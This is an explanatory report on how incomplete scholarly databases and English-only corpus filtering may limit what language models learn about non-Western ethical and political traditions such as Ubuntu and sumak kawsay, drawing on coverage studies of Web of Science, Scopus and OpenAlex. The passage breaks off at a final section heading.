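# How gaps in scholarly databases affect what language models know about ethics and political thought

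## How could a library database affect a language model?

Scholars find one another's work largely through bibliographic databases, searchable catalogues that describe articles, books and other scholarly works and often link to the text. These catalogues are all incomplete, and they disproportionately omit books, humanities journals and writing in languages other than English. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous collections of text, including scholarship. Gaps in the catalogues might therefore cause gaps in the models, so a chatbot could explain Kant or Rawls in detail but offer only a few stock phrases about Yoruba ethics or Islamic political thought. Finding out whether this happens requires some knowledge of how people build the catalogues and the models.

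### Databases that select and databases that gather

A record in a bibliographic database consists of metadata: the work's title, author, date and language, perhaps its licence, and usually an identifier. A citation database also records which works cite which. Eugene Garfield created the Science Citation Index in 1963 with 613 journals and 1.4 million citations (Borrego and Urbano 2025, *OpenAlex*). That index and later ones for the social sciences and for the arts and humanities became Web of Science, which Clarivate now runs. The publisher Elsevier launched a rival, Scopus, in 2004. Universities and funders use citation counts from these databases to judge research, so a journal has a lot to gain from being included.

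According to Clarivate's *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria*, in-house editors judge each journal seeking entry to Web of Science against 28 criteria. Twenty-four concern quality, such as peer review and a regular schedule, and a journal that meets them enters the Emerging Sources Citation Index. The other four concern impact, which the editors judge mainly by citations, and a journal that also meets these can enter the flagship indexes. A journal may publish in any language, but it must supply English titles and abstracts and print its references in Roman script. An ethics journal in Arabic or Hindi can comply only by producing a second, romanised version of its references. Under the impact criteria, most authors and board members should also already have a publication history in Web of Science, which favours scholarly communities already represented there.

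The rules for Scopus are similar. According to its page on *content policy and selection*, Elsevier asks journals for English titles and abstracts, and an outside board weighs, among other things, how often articles in Scopus cite the journal. Books that exist only on paper are ineligible. For other books, the board accepts or rejects a publisher's whole list and does not consider suggestions of single titles, so an important monograph from a small press in Dakar can be included only if the board accepts everything on that press's list.

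OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, by contrast, include whatever they can get. OpenAlex is a nonprofit catalogue that grew out of a discontinued Microsoft one. OpenAlex's *How it's built* lists its sources, which include thousands of university repositories, more than 50 million open-access PDFs (free to read online, though not always free to reuse) and Crossref, an agency with which publishers register DOIs, the permanent identifiers of scholarly works. The catalogue holds nearly 329 million works, according to OpenAlex's *Works Overview*, and its stated policy is to accept works in any field and any language. Semantic Scholar belongs to the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and draws on more than 50 sources, including its own web crawler. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2023) reports that it holds 205 million papers.

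A database that gathers records without selecting them can still have poor coverage. Coverage is the share of existing works of a given kind that a database contains, and such a database can only pick up works that somebody has already registered or posted with a legible description. OpenAlex drops any copy that has neither an identifier nor a usable title. Crossref does not clean the metadata that publishers send, so incomplete records stay incomplete. Borrego and Urbano found no abstract in 40% of OpenAlex's standard records and no references in 64%. They also note that when an article cites something that Web of Science or Scopus does not index, those databases keep the reference as a secondary entry, whereas OpenAlex discards it. For a tradition that argues mainly in books, this removes even the evidence that a missing book exists. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) notes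 in its limitations that Semantic Scholar covers mainly English-language publications.

For language models, though, selectivity may matter less than whether a database contains text to learn from. A model learns almost nothing about a book from a forty-word catalogue entry. Semantic Scholar extracts the full text of papers from their PDFs, and a developer can add that text directly to a training set. Elsevier states in its *content policy and selection* that nobody uses Scopus data to train public generative models.

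### How developers build a language model

Developers rarely disclose what is in their training data or why they chose it, a practice that *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (Klein, Martin and colleagues, 2025) criticizes from the perspective of the humanities. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. It released its Olmo 3 family of models with their data, code and intermediate versions, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of their development. The strongest commercial models are more capable, and how they were trained is mostly secret, so this report uses Olmo 3 to illustrate the process, not to infer what other developers chose.

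The Olmo team began by collecting text. They used 104 snapshots of the web from Common Crawl, a public archive, containing 252.6 billion documents. They also ran a crawler that started from academic sites and paper repositories and collected 238 million PDFs. The crawler obeyed site owners' instructions to stay out and did not bypass paywalls.

Programs then removed spam, adult pages and documents that were too short or too repetitive. A language filter guessed what language each document was in and kept only those it classified as English. These steps removed about 85% of the web documents, and deleting duplicates left 9.7 billion. The PDFs went through a similar process, including a filter for English, which left 108 million.

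Developers must then decide how much to draw from each part of the remaining text. These proportions are called the data mixture. The Olmo team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, scored each on a set of test tasks, fitted a statistical model that predicts scores from proportions, and searched for the proportions with the best predicted average. Among web pages, this sharply raised the share of science, mathematics and software. Under this method, political theory gains a larger share only if it helps small models at the chosen tasks. The team also used upsampling, which means repeating some documents to give them more weight. In one example they give, the best 5% of pages appear seven times and the worst 40% are left out. Academic PDFs made up 13.6% of the final mixture, compared with 0.04% for Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

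The mixture is the pretraining corpus. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers according to how wrong the prediction was. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training continues this process on a much smaller, hand-picked set, which for Olmo 3 was 100 billion tokens chosen to improve coding, mathematics and question answering.

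At this point, a model continues text but does not behave like an assistant. Developers change that in post-training. They train the model on example answers, then on pairs in which one answer is better than the other, and often finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers the model produces itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 procedure but stopped before reinforcement learning, using 2.1 million examples and 150,000 pairs. A model is unlikely to learn much Confucian scholarship from this material, but it could easily learn a way of giving advice.

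### The chain and its two routes

The claim that database gaps shape what models say about ethics and politics is really a chain of claims:

- A database indexes a work or leaves it out.
- The work becomes easier or harder to find online as a result.
- Its text enters a pretraining corpus or does not.
- The model learns the ideas in it well or badly.
- The model's answers about values change.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because any of them can be false while the others are true. Showing that Scopus omits most African philosophy journals supports only the first claim. Showing that a work is missing from a corpus requires searching the corpus. Showing that its absence did any harm requires testing the model, and preferably training a second model with the work included. Training-data tracing, which searches a corpus for passages that match what a model wrote, can show that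 the passages resemble the output but not that they caused it.

There are two routes from the top of that list to the bottom. In the direct route, developers build a corpus from a database, so the corpus lacks whatever the database lacks, even if the missing work is easy to find online. Earlier Olmo models, for example, trained on peS2o, a collection of papers drawn from Semantic Scholar. Klein and colleagues mention another case, the Pile, an influential open corpus that includes material from the biomedical database PubMed and the preprint server arXiv. The direct route is the easier one to check because anyone can inspect a public corpus. Developers can also abandon it, as the institute did for Olmo 3 when it replaced peS2o with the PDF crawl described above.

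Indexing affects language models indirectly by changing what scholars read, cite, link to and eventually write, which changes the web that crawlers copy. In *content policy and selection*, Elsevier tells publishers that millions of Scopus users read indexed titles and go on to cite them. Elsevier has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is believable. *Citation Parsing and Analysis with Language Models* (2025) reports that for over fifty years, people have made funding and tenure decisions without data on research in the Global South comparable to the data for the North. A lecturer whose promotion depends on indexed articles has a good reason to write one in English instead of a book in Amharic. If that happens often, some of the scholarship that crawlers don't find is missing because nobody wrote it.

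The indirect route is hard to confirm because other causes produce the same pattern. A Portuguese article on political theory may appear in SciELO, a regional index (a database devoted to one region or language area), but not in Scopus. It will be absent from Olmo 3's corpus, but it would be absent even if Scopus listed it, because the language filter removes Portuguese. An article in a flagship Web of Science journal may also be missing because it sits behind a paywall that a polite crawler never passes, while an unindexed journal that is free to read in English is included. A correlation between gaps in a model's knowledge and gaps in a database therefore can't show whether the database caused them.

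### Knowing a tradition and drawing on it

Gaps in a library database could affect two different things, a language model's knowledge of a tradition and the values it expresses. Knowledge of a tradition is how accurately and fully the model can describe and use that tradition's concepts, authors and arguments. Expressed values are the moral and political judgements the model gives when someone asks for them or wants advice.

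A language model may be able to explain a philosophy without drawing on it when giving advice. Ubuntu, which has roots in southern Africa, is an example. *Towards an Ethical AI Curriculum* (2026) gives its usual summary, "I am because we are", and *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes it as interconnectedness, interdependence and communal responsibility. A model could explain all this and name the philosophers who have developed it. But if a user in Durban asked whether to take a job abroad and leave ageing parents behind, the same model might discuss career growth, personal boundaries and guilt without mentioning Ubuntu.

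Critics do not always distinguish between how a model writes stories and what it can explain when asked. *Insidious by Design* (2026) argues that models trained on Western data cannot represent the relational person of Ubuntu thought, and cites their African characters, whose personhood consists mostly of family sacrifice and communal duty. The stories may well reflect individualist assumptions, but they do not show how the same model would explain Ubuntu if asked.

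Experiments on related subjects suggest that a language model can contain knowledge that an ordinary question does not bring out. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it gave the correct answer, green. Across seven models and several languages, stating the user's country usually raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points over just asking in the local language.

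*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers a topic closer to ethics. The researchers collected over 2,020 taboos from 77 countries and territories and tested each in two ways. A direct question asks, for example, whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. A trap question hides the taboo in a harmless-looking request. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 71% of the direct questions right and gave an offensive or harmful answer to 87% of the traps. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gets about half right, so 71% is not evidence of deep knowledge. The researchers designed the traps to elicit bad answers, so the 87% is a poor guide to how the model behaves in everyday conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also well behind the current models. Still, a different test in *AdaCultureSafe*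 (2026) gave a compatible result, with almost no correlation between how much a model knew about a culture and how respectfully it answered.

None of these studies tested a philosophical tradition, and a taboo about hats differs greatly from a theory of personhood. If the pattern holds for philosophy, adding Ubuntu scholarship to a corpus could improve a model's explanations without changing its advice. The opposite is also possible, since a model might absorb communal values from novels and interviews that never use the word "Ubuntu".

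Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, gave models conversations with hints about where the user lived, then asked for a temperature, distance or price. After two hints, the models could almost always name the country, but they often answered in the wrong units. When told to work out the user's background before answering, the best models chose the right units about as often as they identified the right country. Those models did not need more text about Celsius and Fahrenheit, because they had already learned about both.

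## Which scholarship do the databases leave out?

Some studies measure what share of a database is in English. Others take a list of journals from another source and check how many of them the database contains. Only the second method measures coverage, because a database could be 96% English either because it misses most work in other languages or because scholars write little in them. The language shares are still worth starting with, because people often quote them and they vary so much between databases.

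### How much of each database is in English

In *Large-scale comparison of bibliographic data sources*, Visser, van Eck and Waltman (2020) compared Scopus with Web of Science, Crossref, Dimensions (a commercial database that aims to include everything) and Microsoft Academic, the catalogue from which OpenAlex grew. They matched documents from 2008 to 2017 one by one. English-language documents made up 96% of Web of Science, 90% of Scopus and 86% of Dimensions. They had no language data for Crossref or Microsoft Academic.

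Their research centre's version of Web of Science lacked the Book Citation Index and the less selective Emerging Sources Citation Index. Moskaleva and Akoev (2019), in *Non-English language publications in Citation Indexes*, report a relatively high share of non-English documents in the Emerging Sources index. The 96% therefore applies to the older and more selective indexes, and the English share of Web of Science as a whole is probably somewhat lower.

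The databases also hold different non-English documents. Scopus held 78% of all the documents in this version of Web of Science (about 18 million of 23 million), but only 57% of the non-English ones. Only 21% of the non-English documents in Scopus had a match in Web of Science. A little of this difference comes from failures to match records of the same document. In one case, Scopus had translated a Chinese title that Microsoft Academic kept in Chinese characters. But when Visser and colleagues checked 120 unmatched documents by hand, they found only eight that they should have matched.

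OpenAlex has a lower share of works in English, but that share is harder to measure because the language labels are guesses. Until late 2025, OpenAlex ran a program called langdetect on each work's abstract, or on its title if there was no abstract, but not on the full text. Many articles in other languages have an English title and abstract, which Web of Science and Scopus both require, so the program labelled a Chinese article with an English abstract as English.

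Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex*, measured the resulting error. They drew 6,836 articles from the years 2000 to 2020, sampling each language label separately. Fourteen coders looked for the full texts and could establish the language of 5,747 articles. After weighting these results to represent the whole database, the researchers put the English share at 68%, compared with 75% according to the labels. They estimated that about 5.5 million Chinese articles and 4 million Russian ones were labelled as English. Correcting the labels nearly tripled the number of Russian articles and nearly doubled the number of Chinese ones. The French and German counts didn't rise, because more English articles were mislabelled as French or German than the reverse. Langdetect also supports only 55 languages, and Serbian isn't among them, so it couldn't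 label a Serbian article correctly.

The same paper puts English at 96.4% of articles in Web of Science, which leaves 3.6% for all other languages. Their share in OpenAlex is 32% after the language labels are corrected, nearly nine times as high. With the uncorrected labels, it is 25%, about seven times as high.

The gap is real, but "nine times" is too precise, because the two figures are not strictly comparable. The coders corrected the language labels of only one database. Borrego and Urbano describe a study by Mongeon and colleagues that found no clear difference in the accuracy of these labels between the two databases, so the Web of Science figure may be off as well. If its labels also overstate English by seven percentage points, its non-English share would be 10.6%, and OpenAlex's would still be three times as large. The databases also differ in what they count as an article. The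 coders found 1,107 documents that were not research articles or had not appeared in an academic journal, and the editors of Web of Science would have excluded many of these.

Both OpenAlex figures are also out of date. On 4 November 2025, *Data Version 2 ("Walden") is now default for OpenAlex* (Priem, 2025) announced a rebuilt database with 190 million added works and a new method of identifying languages. According to OpenAlex, the new method identifies many more works as non-English, and staff who checked a sample of the changed labels found the vast majority correct. The blog post *Walden* records further updates in January and February 2026. English works may well make up less than 68% of the current version.

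### Coverage measured against outside lists

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond openness*, tested OpenAlex against a Chinese list of 1,987 core journals, which Peking University Library compiles with other libraries and experts. They searched for each journal by the serial number of its print edition and found 734, or 37%. They found 70% of the journals in the biological sciences, but only 19% in philosophy and religion (7 of 37), 15% in politics and law (10 of 66) and 8% in literature.

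OpenAlex also lacks most of the articles in the journals it includes. For the 734 journals, it held 24% of the articles listed by Wanfang Data, a Chinese provider that employs one of the researchers. The share was higher in philosophy and religion, at 34%. If the 30 missing journals in that field each publish about as many articles as the seven included ones, OpenAlex has roughly 6% of the articles in China's core philosophy and religion journals. The true figure is probably a little higher, because some OpenAlex records lack the journal's number, so the search missed them. More than 94% of the articles found in OpenAlex came from the old Microsoft catalogue, and OpenAlex has added few since that catalogue closed.

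Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck (2024), in *Coverage and metadata completeness and accuracy of African research publications in OpenAlex*, counted articles published from 1996 to 2022 in journals based in Africa. They found 1.06 million in OpenAlex, 393,000 in Scopus and 358,000 in Web of Science. They also compared OpenAlex with African Journals Online, a regional index of over 700 journals. OpenAlex held 98% of the articles that had a unique DOI, but the comparison excluded the 54% of the index's 205,029 articles that have no DOI. OpenAlex might hold all of those or none, so its coverage of the index could be anywhere from 45% to 99%. The index itself lacks many journals in local languages, so even complete coverage of it would leave out much of the work those journals publish.

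Latin American journals are often "diamond" journals, which charge neither readers nor authors. Simard, Basson and colleagues (2024), in *The open access coverage of OpenAlex, Scopus and Web of Science*, studied journals in the Directory of Open Access Journals, which examines a journal's practices before listing it. Latin America and the Caribbean publish nearly a quarter of the directory's diamond journals, and most of these are in neither Web of Science nor Scopus. Brazil publishes more diamond journals in the social sciences and humanities than any other country, and most of those are also missing from both databases. *Research on Diamond Open Access in the Long Shadow of Science Policy* (2025) reports that OpenAlex includes 87% of the directory's diamond journals, compared with 28% for Scopus and 22% for Web of Science. The same review cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the world's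 diamond journals are not in the directory.

A broader search finds some of these journals. Open Journal Systems is free software for running a journal, and Khanna, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Recalibrating the scope of scholarly publishing*, used its automatic update signals to find 25,671 journals that were active in 2020. About 80% were in the Global South. Web of Science included 1.2% of the journals and Scopus 5.7%. The researchers belong to the project that makes the software. Indonesia alone accounts for 45% of the journals and African states for only 2.4%, so the study is little help in judging coverage of Africa. For OpenAlex, Simard and colleagues quote a figure of 63.8% from this study, but the review of diamond journals attributes 13.2% to it, which is hard to reconcile with the 87% in the same review.

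The broadest benchmark is Ulrich's, a commercial directory of periodicals. *The Journal Coverage of Web of Science and Scopus* (Mongeon and Paul-Hus, 2015) found 63,013 active academic journals in it and matched them with the two databases. The data are from 2014 and exclude the Emerging Sources index, so coverage has probably improved since. The table gives percentages calculated from the paper's journal counts, alongside the newer results.

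| Outside list | Web of Science | Scopus | OpenAlex | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese core journals, 2023 | not tested | not tested | 37% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Diamond journals in the Directory of Open Access Journals | 22% | 28% | 87% | *Research on Diamond Open Access in the Long Shadow of Science Policy* |
| Journals using Open Journal Systems, 2020 | 1.2% | 5.7% | 63.8% | Khanna and colleagues; Simard and colleagues |
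| Social science journals in Ulrich's, 2014 | 13% | 25% | not tested | Mongeon and Paul-Hus |
| Arts and humanities journals in Ulrich's, 2014 | 12% | 19% | not tested | Mongeon and Paul-Hus |

Coverage also differs a lot within Europe. Moskaleva and Akoev cite a study that found Web of Science included 50.4% of Denmark's publications in the social sciences and humanities, compared with 15% of Poland's.

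### Why works go missing

The diamond journals give the clearest evidence of how selection criteria affect coverage, because all three databases can be compared against the same list. OpenAlex has 87% of the listed journals, while the two selective databases each have less than a third. Rejections by editors explain only part of the difference, since a small volunteer-run journal may never apply.

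**English abstracts.** None of these studies counts how many journals Web of Science and Scopus reject for lack of English abstracts, so the size of this effect is unknown. The side effect on language labels is easier to see. All the articles that Zhang and colleagues examined came from journals that publish in Chinese, yet the older version of OpenAlex labelled 92% of them English and 5% Chinese. Many of the records came from the English version of CNKI, a large Chinese platform. Anyone who searched OpenAlex for work in Chinese would have missed nearly all of these articles, even though the database contained them.

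**Missing DOIs.** OpenAlex depends heavily on Crossref, so it has more trouble finding journals that cannot afford DOIs or see no use for them. In China, the problem arises mostly after registration. Wanfang lists 7.2 million DOIs for articles in the core journals, but Chinese journals register with Chinese agencies, which do not share their records openly in bulk as Crossref does. The agencies' forms also lack fields for abstracts and references. Only 27% of the Chinese articles in OpenAlex had a DOI attached.

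**Thin metadata.** Among African articles with DOIs, those also in Scopus or Web of Science have much fuller OpenAlex records than the rest. Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck found abstracts for 93% of the first group and 62% of the second, and references for 85% and 31%. In *Evaluating Multilingual Metadata Quality in Crossref*, Donathan, Nason and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 519,665 Crossref records and found that non-English and multilingual records were not a major source of errors and were in a few respects more complete than English ones. The gap among African articles is compatible with this result, because Crossref contains only the work of publishers that register with it, and a publisher may lack staff and money whatever language it uses.

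Comparisons of metadata by language can also mislead. Counts in *Sorting the Babble in Babel* (2025) imply that in December 2024 OpenAlex had abstracts for 59% of the records labelled English, 80% of those labelled Indonesian and only 3% of those labelled Japanese. The low Japanese figure does not necessarily show neglect of Japanese scholarship, because the old program judged language from the abstract. A Japanese article with an English abstract would usually have been labelled English, and the Japanese label would have gone mainly to articles without one.

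**Books.** Bonaccorsi (2025), in *The New Alliance*, explains why databases built around journals handle books badly. Once a database accepts a journal, it adds every later article automatically, but books have to be added one at a time, and there is no agreed list of scholarly books to choose from. Scopus has about 28,000 active journals, whereas the organisation that issues ISBNs, the standard numbers for books, has 42 million books in its database, most of them presumably not scholarly. Citations in books are also hard to extract, because authors put them in footnotes or running text in many formats and often without a DOI. Bonaccorsi gives no coverage rate for books, which would be difficult to calculate without an agreed list.

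Visser and colleagues measured part of this gap, finding that Dimensions and Crossref held many more book chapters than Scopus, which had matches for only a small share of them. Scopus also excludes book reviews, which Web of Science includes. This is a further loss for philosophy, where books matter a great deal, because a review at least records that a book exists and outlines its argument.

### Does selection mainly remove weaker work?

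Selective databases leave work out by design, and Moskaleva and Akoev defend this, writing that the databases' policies admit "only the best material". They also report that over 25% of the documents in the Arts & Humanities Citation Index, one of the flagship parts of Web of Science, were not in English in the years they studied. National indexes for China, Korea and Russia, and SciELO for Latin America, are on the Web of Science platform but separate from its core collection.

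The 96% figure for Web of Science comes mostly from the sciences, and applying it to philosophy would badly overstate the dominance of English. But the 25% figure covers only what the humanities index contains, not what it omits. By the 2014 count, Web of Science lacked about seven in eight of the arts and humanities journals in Ulrich's. French is the humanities index's main language after English, so much of its linguistic variety may be European. By contrast, Simard and colleagues found that 27% of diamond journals in the social sciences and humanities publish only in languages other than English, and another 49% accept work in English and at least one other language.

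It is harder to tell whether the omitted journals are worse. Khanna and colleagues checked the journals in their study against two lists of "predatory" journals, which take authors' fees and do little or no real peer review. Only 1.0% were on one list and 1.4% on the other. That is evidence against the idea that most unindexed journals are fraudulent, but an honest journal can still publish weak papers. The open-access directory gives somewhat better evidence because it vets its journals. Scopus and Web of Science together still leave out about 70% of its social science and humanities journals, both those that charge authors and those that don't. In biomedicine, they leave out only 23% of the journals that charge. Clarivate and Elsevier may set a higher standard than the directory does, but that would not explain why humanities journals fail so much more often, unless those journals are worse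 or the criteria suit them badly.

There is some reason to suspect the criteria, since both companies weigh citations and count them mainly within their own databases. If the people who cite a Portuguese ethics journal write in other journals that the database lacks, their citations don't help it. Non-English humanities work that does get in can be well cited. Moskaleva and Akoev found that Spanish-language humanities publications in Web of Science had a citation score of 1.76, adjusted for field and year, while all humanities publications from the same country scored 1.54. In most other fields they examined, work in the national language was cited less. These publications had already passed selection, so their scores can't show how excluded work would have fared.

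The Chinese results are the hardest to explain by quality. OpenAlex applies no quality test, yet it was missing four-fifths of the philosophy and religion journals on a benchmark list that Chinese librarians and experts had selected. None of these studies had qualified readers grade indexed and unindexed articles without knowing which were which. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to believe that selective databases exclude a lot of poor work and also a lot of sound work in the humanities, in unknown proportions.

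### Does indexing push scholars into English?

Several scholars describe pressure to publish in indexed or "international" journals rather than local ones. Khanna et al. quote Syed Farid Alatas, who describes colleagues in the Global South as "torn between" journals in Web of Science and local publication in their own languages. Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck describe similar pressure in Africa. Academic publishing grew in parts of the continent in the 1960s, but institutions later gave priority to "international" journals, and long-established national ones lost standing. Northern publishers promoted their indexes as marks of quality, and Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck cite the Beninese philosopher Paulin Hountondji for this history.

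The statistical evidence is weaker. Moskaleva and Akoev took 159 journals that publish in English and at least one other language and compared their share of English articles with their impact factor, a measure of how often other articles cite a journal's recent work. From 2006 to 2016, the two rose and fell together in the natural sciences (a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect) and in the social sciences (0.76). In the humanities, the correlation was 0.30, which could easily be chance because there were only eight journals. The calculation uses yearly averages, and two things that both increase over a decade will correlate even if neither affects the other. The researchers call their analysis "rather crude". An editor in political science might still favour English because of these results, while an editor in philosophy would have little reason to.

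Many scholars also continue to publish in their own languages. Zhang and colleagues cite figures showing that Chinese-language journals published about 997,300 natural science articles in 2023, while Chinese researchers published about 728,700 in Science Citation Index journals. Journals that use Open Journal Systems published nearly a million items in 2020, and about half of those journals publish mainly in a language other than English. Even in Web of Science and Scopus, the number of non-English documents has grown since 2000, though their share has fallen because the number of English documents has grown faster.

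A convincing test would follow the same scholars before and after their university began to reward indexed articles, and compare them with scholars at universities whose rules stayed the same. None of these studies does that. Such rewards could increase or reduce what language models learn from these scholars. A Nigerian philosopher who switches from Yoruba to English produces text that an English-only filter will keep, so a model might learn more from that philosopher's work. It would learn less if the switch also changed the subject, for instance from a Yoruba concept that local readers argue about to a question that interests referees in London.

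## Is ethical and political thought affected more than other fields?

Databases cover ethics and political thought much less fully than the natural sciences, but probably no less fully than the other humanities. OpenAlex included most of China's core journals in biology, but less than a fifth of those in philosophy or politics and an even smaller share of those in literature. A database that favours English loses little physics, because a physicist in Warsaw writes for much the same English-language journals as one in Boston. It is more likely to miss political theory, which a scholar in Warsaw may well write in Polish for Polish voters.

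### Why these subjects are exposed

National databases, which try to record everything a country's researchers publish, show how much work in local languages the big indexes miss. In *Multilingual Publishing in the Social Sciences and Humanities*, Kulczycki, Guns and colleagues collected 164,218 peer-reviewed articles published from 2013 to 2015 from the databases of the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Flanders, Norway, Poland and Slovenia. About 57% were in the local language. Web of Science included 58.5% of the English articles but only 3.4% of the local-language ones, and Scopus included 65.9% and 8.0%. More than half of the articles came from Poland, so these percentages describe Poland better than Norway, where scholars wrote 85% of their articles in English.

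The same study suggests that philosophy is not an extreme case. Local languages were most common in law, history and the arts, and least common in psychology and economics. *Publication patterns in the social sciences and humanities* (Kulczycki, Engels and colleagues, 2018) found that journal articles and publications in English were both becoming more common in all the countries it covered.

Coverage is worse for books because the databases were developed around journals. Web of Science has added an index of books, but Liu, Ni and Hu (2023) write in *Web of Science Core Collection's coverage expansion* that this has not fully corrected the imbalance between disciplines.

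Much ethical and political thought is also commentary on older texts, which ties it to the language of those texts. Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues (2017) found in *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy* that 98% of 882 citations in three leading journals on the history of Chinese philosophy were to works first written in Chinese. A database that omits such journals loses an entire scholarly discussion, because the articles mostly discuss texts and scholars from the same tradition.

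### A concept debated mainly in Spanish

*Sumak kawsay* is a phrase in Kichwa, an indigenous language of Ecuador. The usual Spanish translation is *buen vivir*, and English writers use "living well", "good living" or the Spanish. It describes well-being as living in harmony with one's community and with nature, in contrast to accumulation and consumption. Ecuador's 2008 constitution makes it a national goal and gives rights to nature. "The good life" would be a misleading translation, because in English-language ethics that phrase usually refers to what makes one person's life go well.

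*Bibliometric and Contextual Analysis on Scientific Production Concerning Sumak Kawsay in Scopus* (Mantilla and Vercoutère Quinche, 2021) describes three schools of interpretation of *sumak kawsay*. Culturalists treat indigenous identity and thought as its essence. Ecologists call it a concept still under construction and use it to argue against the destruction of nature. Eco-Marxists hold that a society of *buen vivir* must be anti-capitalist. Scholars also disagree about the idea's origin. One linguist reports that the phrase appears in no Kichwa dictionary, and a researcher in the Cayambe area found that people there seldom used it in daily life. Mantilla and Vercoutère Quinche conclude that the idea took shape in the political struggles that led to Ecuador's constitution. Someone who had read only that *sumak kawsay* is "ancient Andean wisdom" would not know that its origin is disputed.

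Scopus held 311 documents on the concept and its Bolivian counterpart, *suma qamaña*, none from before 2009. Ecuador produced 75, Spain 54, the United States 49 and the United Kingdom 27. The study gives no breakdown by language, but Ecuador and Spain's lead suggests that the debate is mostly in Spanish. Only four of the documents were books, and 23 were book chapters.

The most-cited article, however, is Eduardo Gudynas's "Buen Vivir: Today's Tomorrow", which is in English. English readers can therefore learn about the concept but may get a partial view. Gudynas belongs to a group of heavily cited authors with similar positions, who promote *sumak kawsay* as a workable alternative to conventional development and offer little empirical evidence. Mantilla and Vercoutère Quinche also found nobody from Ecuador's indigenous peoples among the most-cited authors. Even a database with every Spanish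 article on the subject would contain mostly non-indigenous authors' accounts of indigenous thought.

### Coverage of humanities and history journals

In 2014, Web of Science lacked most of the arts and humanities journals listed in Ulrich's directory, and it has grown faster in other fields. According to Liu and colleagues, the Arts & Humanities Citation Index covered about 1.7 times as many articles and reviews from 2020 as from 2001, compared with 2.6 times as many in the science index and nearly 4.5 times as many in the social science index. Humanities scholars may have increased their output more slowly, so these figures don't show that coverage of the humanities fell.

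The total number of items in the humanities index hardly changed over those twenty years. Articles rose from about 31,000 to 54,000 a year, so other items, many of them book reviews, must have fallen by a similar amount.

Historians publish much of the work on political thought, so the coverage of history journals matters too. In *A bibliometric analysis of the coverage of historical journals*, Mayhew, Henkel and colleagues combined the lists of two specialist databases to get 2,789 peer-reviewed history journals. Web of Science indexed 36% of them, Scopus indexed 47%, and 49% were in at least one of the two. German-language journals made up 9.5% of the full list but 7.4% of the indexed journals. Scopus, however, over-represented French and Portuguese journals.

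These rates are far higher than the Ulrich's figures for the humanities, probably because the benchmark is narrower. One of the two specialist databases covers only the history of the United States and Canada, and American and British publishers produce 49% of the journals on the combined list. A list with more journals from Africa or Asia would probably give lower coverage.

### How rarely English-language philosophy cites anything else

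A database can also list work that hardly anyone in another language community reads. To study this, Schwitzgebel and colleagues recorded the original language of works cited in recent issues of twelve journals, including *Ethics* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. These were the top twelve journals in a 2013 poll on a well-known philosophy blog. They counted translations under the original language, so an English edition of Kant counted as German.

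The 93 articles contained 3,556 citations, 97% of them to works first written in English. Nearly three-quarters of the articles cited only works first written in English. Such works made up only 19% of citations to works from before 1850, compared with all but one of the 2,166 citations to works published since 2000.

Journals in other languages cited much more widely. The European sample in the table is a convenience sample of articles in French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Polish from journals in JSTOR, a large digital library. The Chinese and Spanish journals, by contrast, came mainly from national or international rankings.

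| Journals | Articles | Citations | To works in the journal's own language | To works in English | To works in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite English-language | 93 | 3,556 | 97% | (same) | 3% |
| Other European languages | 96 | 2,883 | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Elite Chinese-language | 208 | 2,929 | 51% | 31% | 17% |
| Elite Spanish-language | 312 | 8,421 | 20% | 44% | 36% |

Collecting text in a tradition's language may not represent that tradition well. Articles in the Spanish journals in the table cited English works more than twice as often as Spanish ones. In the Chinese journals that don't specialise in the history of Chinese philosophy, 44% of citations were to English works and 32% to Chinese ones, and the English share rose from 34% in 1996 to 49% in 2016. A corpus of general philosophy articles in Spanish or Chinese would therefore contain a lot of discussion of English-language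 philosophy.

In one of the remaining two analyses, the researchers found that 96% of 562 editorial board members at fifteen elite English-language journals worked in countries where most people speak English. Only four worked outside both those countries and Europe. The other analysis covered the 100 authors born since 1900 who are cited most in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, a free online reference work. Only one, Jürgen Habermas, had spent most of his career outside the English-speaking world and written mainly in a language other than English. Simone de Beauvoir and Michel Foucault were not in the top 267.

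Newer data show little change. Contesi (2023), in *Stylistic appearances and linguistic diversity*, examined the boards of the top ten journals in a 2022 ranking and found that 97% of members were in English-speaking countries, compared with 98% for the top ten in the earlier data. The share of non-native English speakers had risen from 7% to 11%.

None of this evidence compares philosophy with other fields. *Epistemic Challenges Faced by Non-native English Speakers in Philosophy* (Peters, Cimendereli et al., 2025) cites a report that 98% of publications in some fields are in English. A 97% citation rate would be unremarkable in such a field, but it is striking in philosophy because so much of the work appears in other languages. The counts also don't cover political theory separately. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* and *Ethics* publish some of it, but political theorists in politics departments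 have their own journals and may cite differently.

### Unlisted or uncited?

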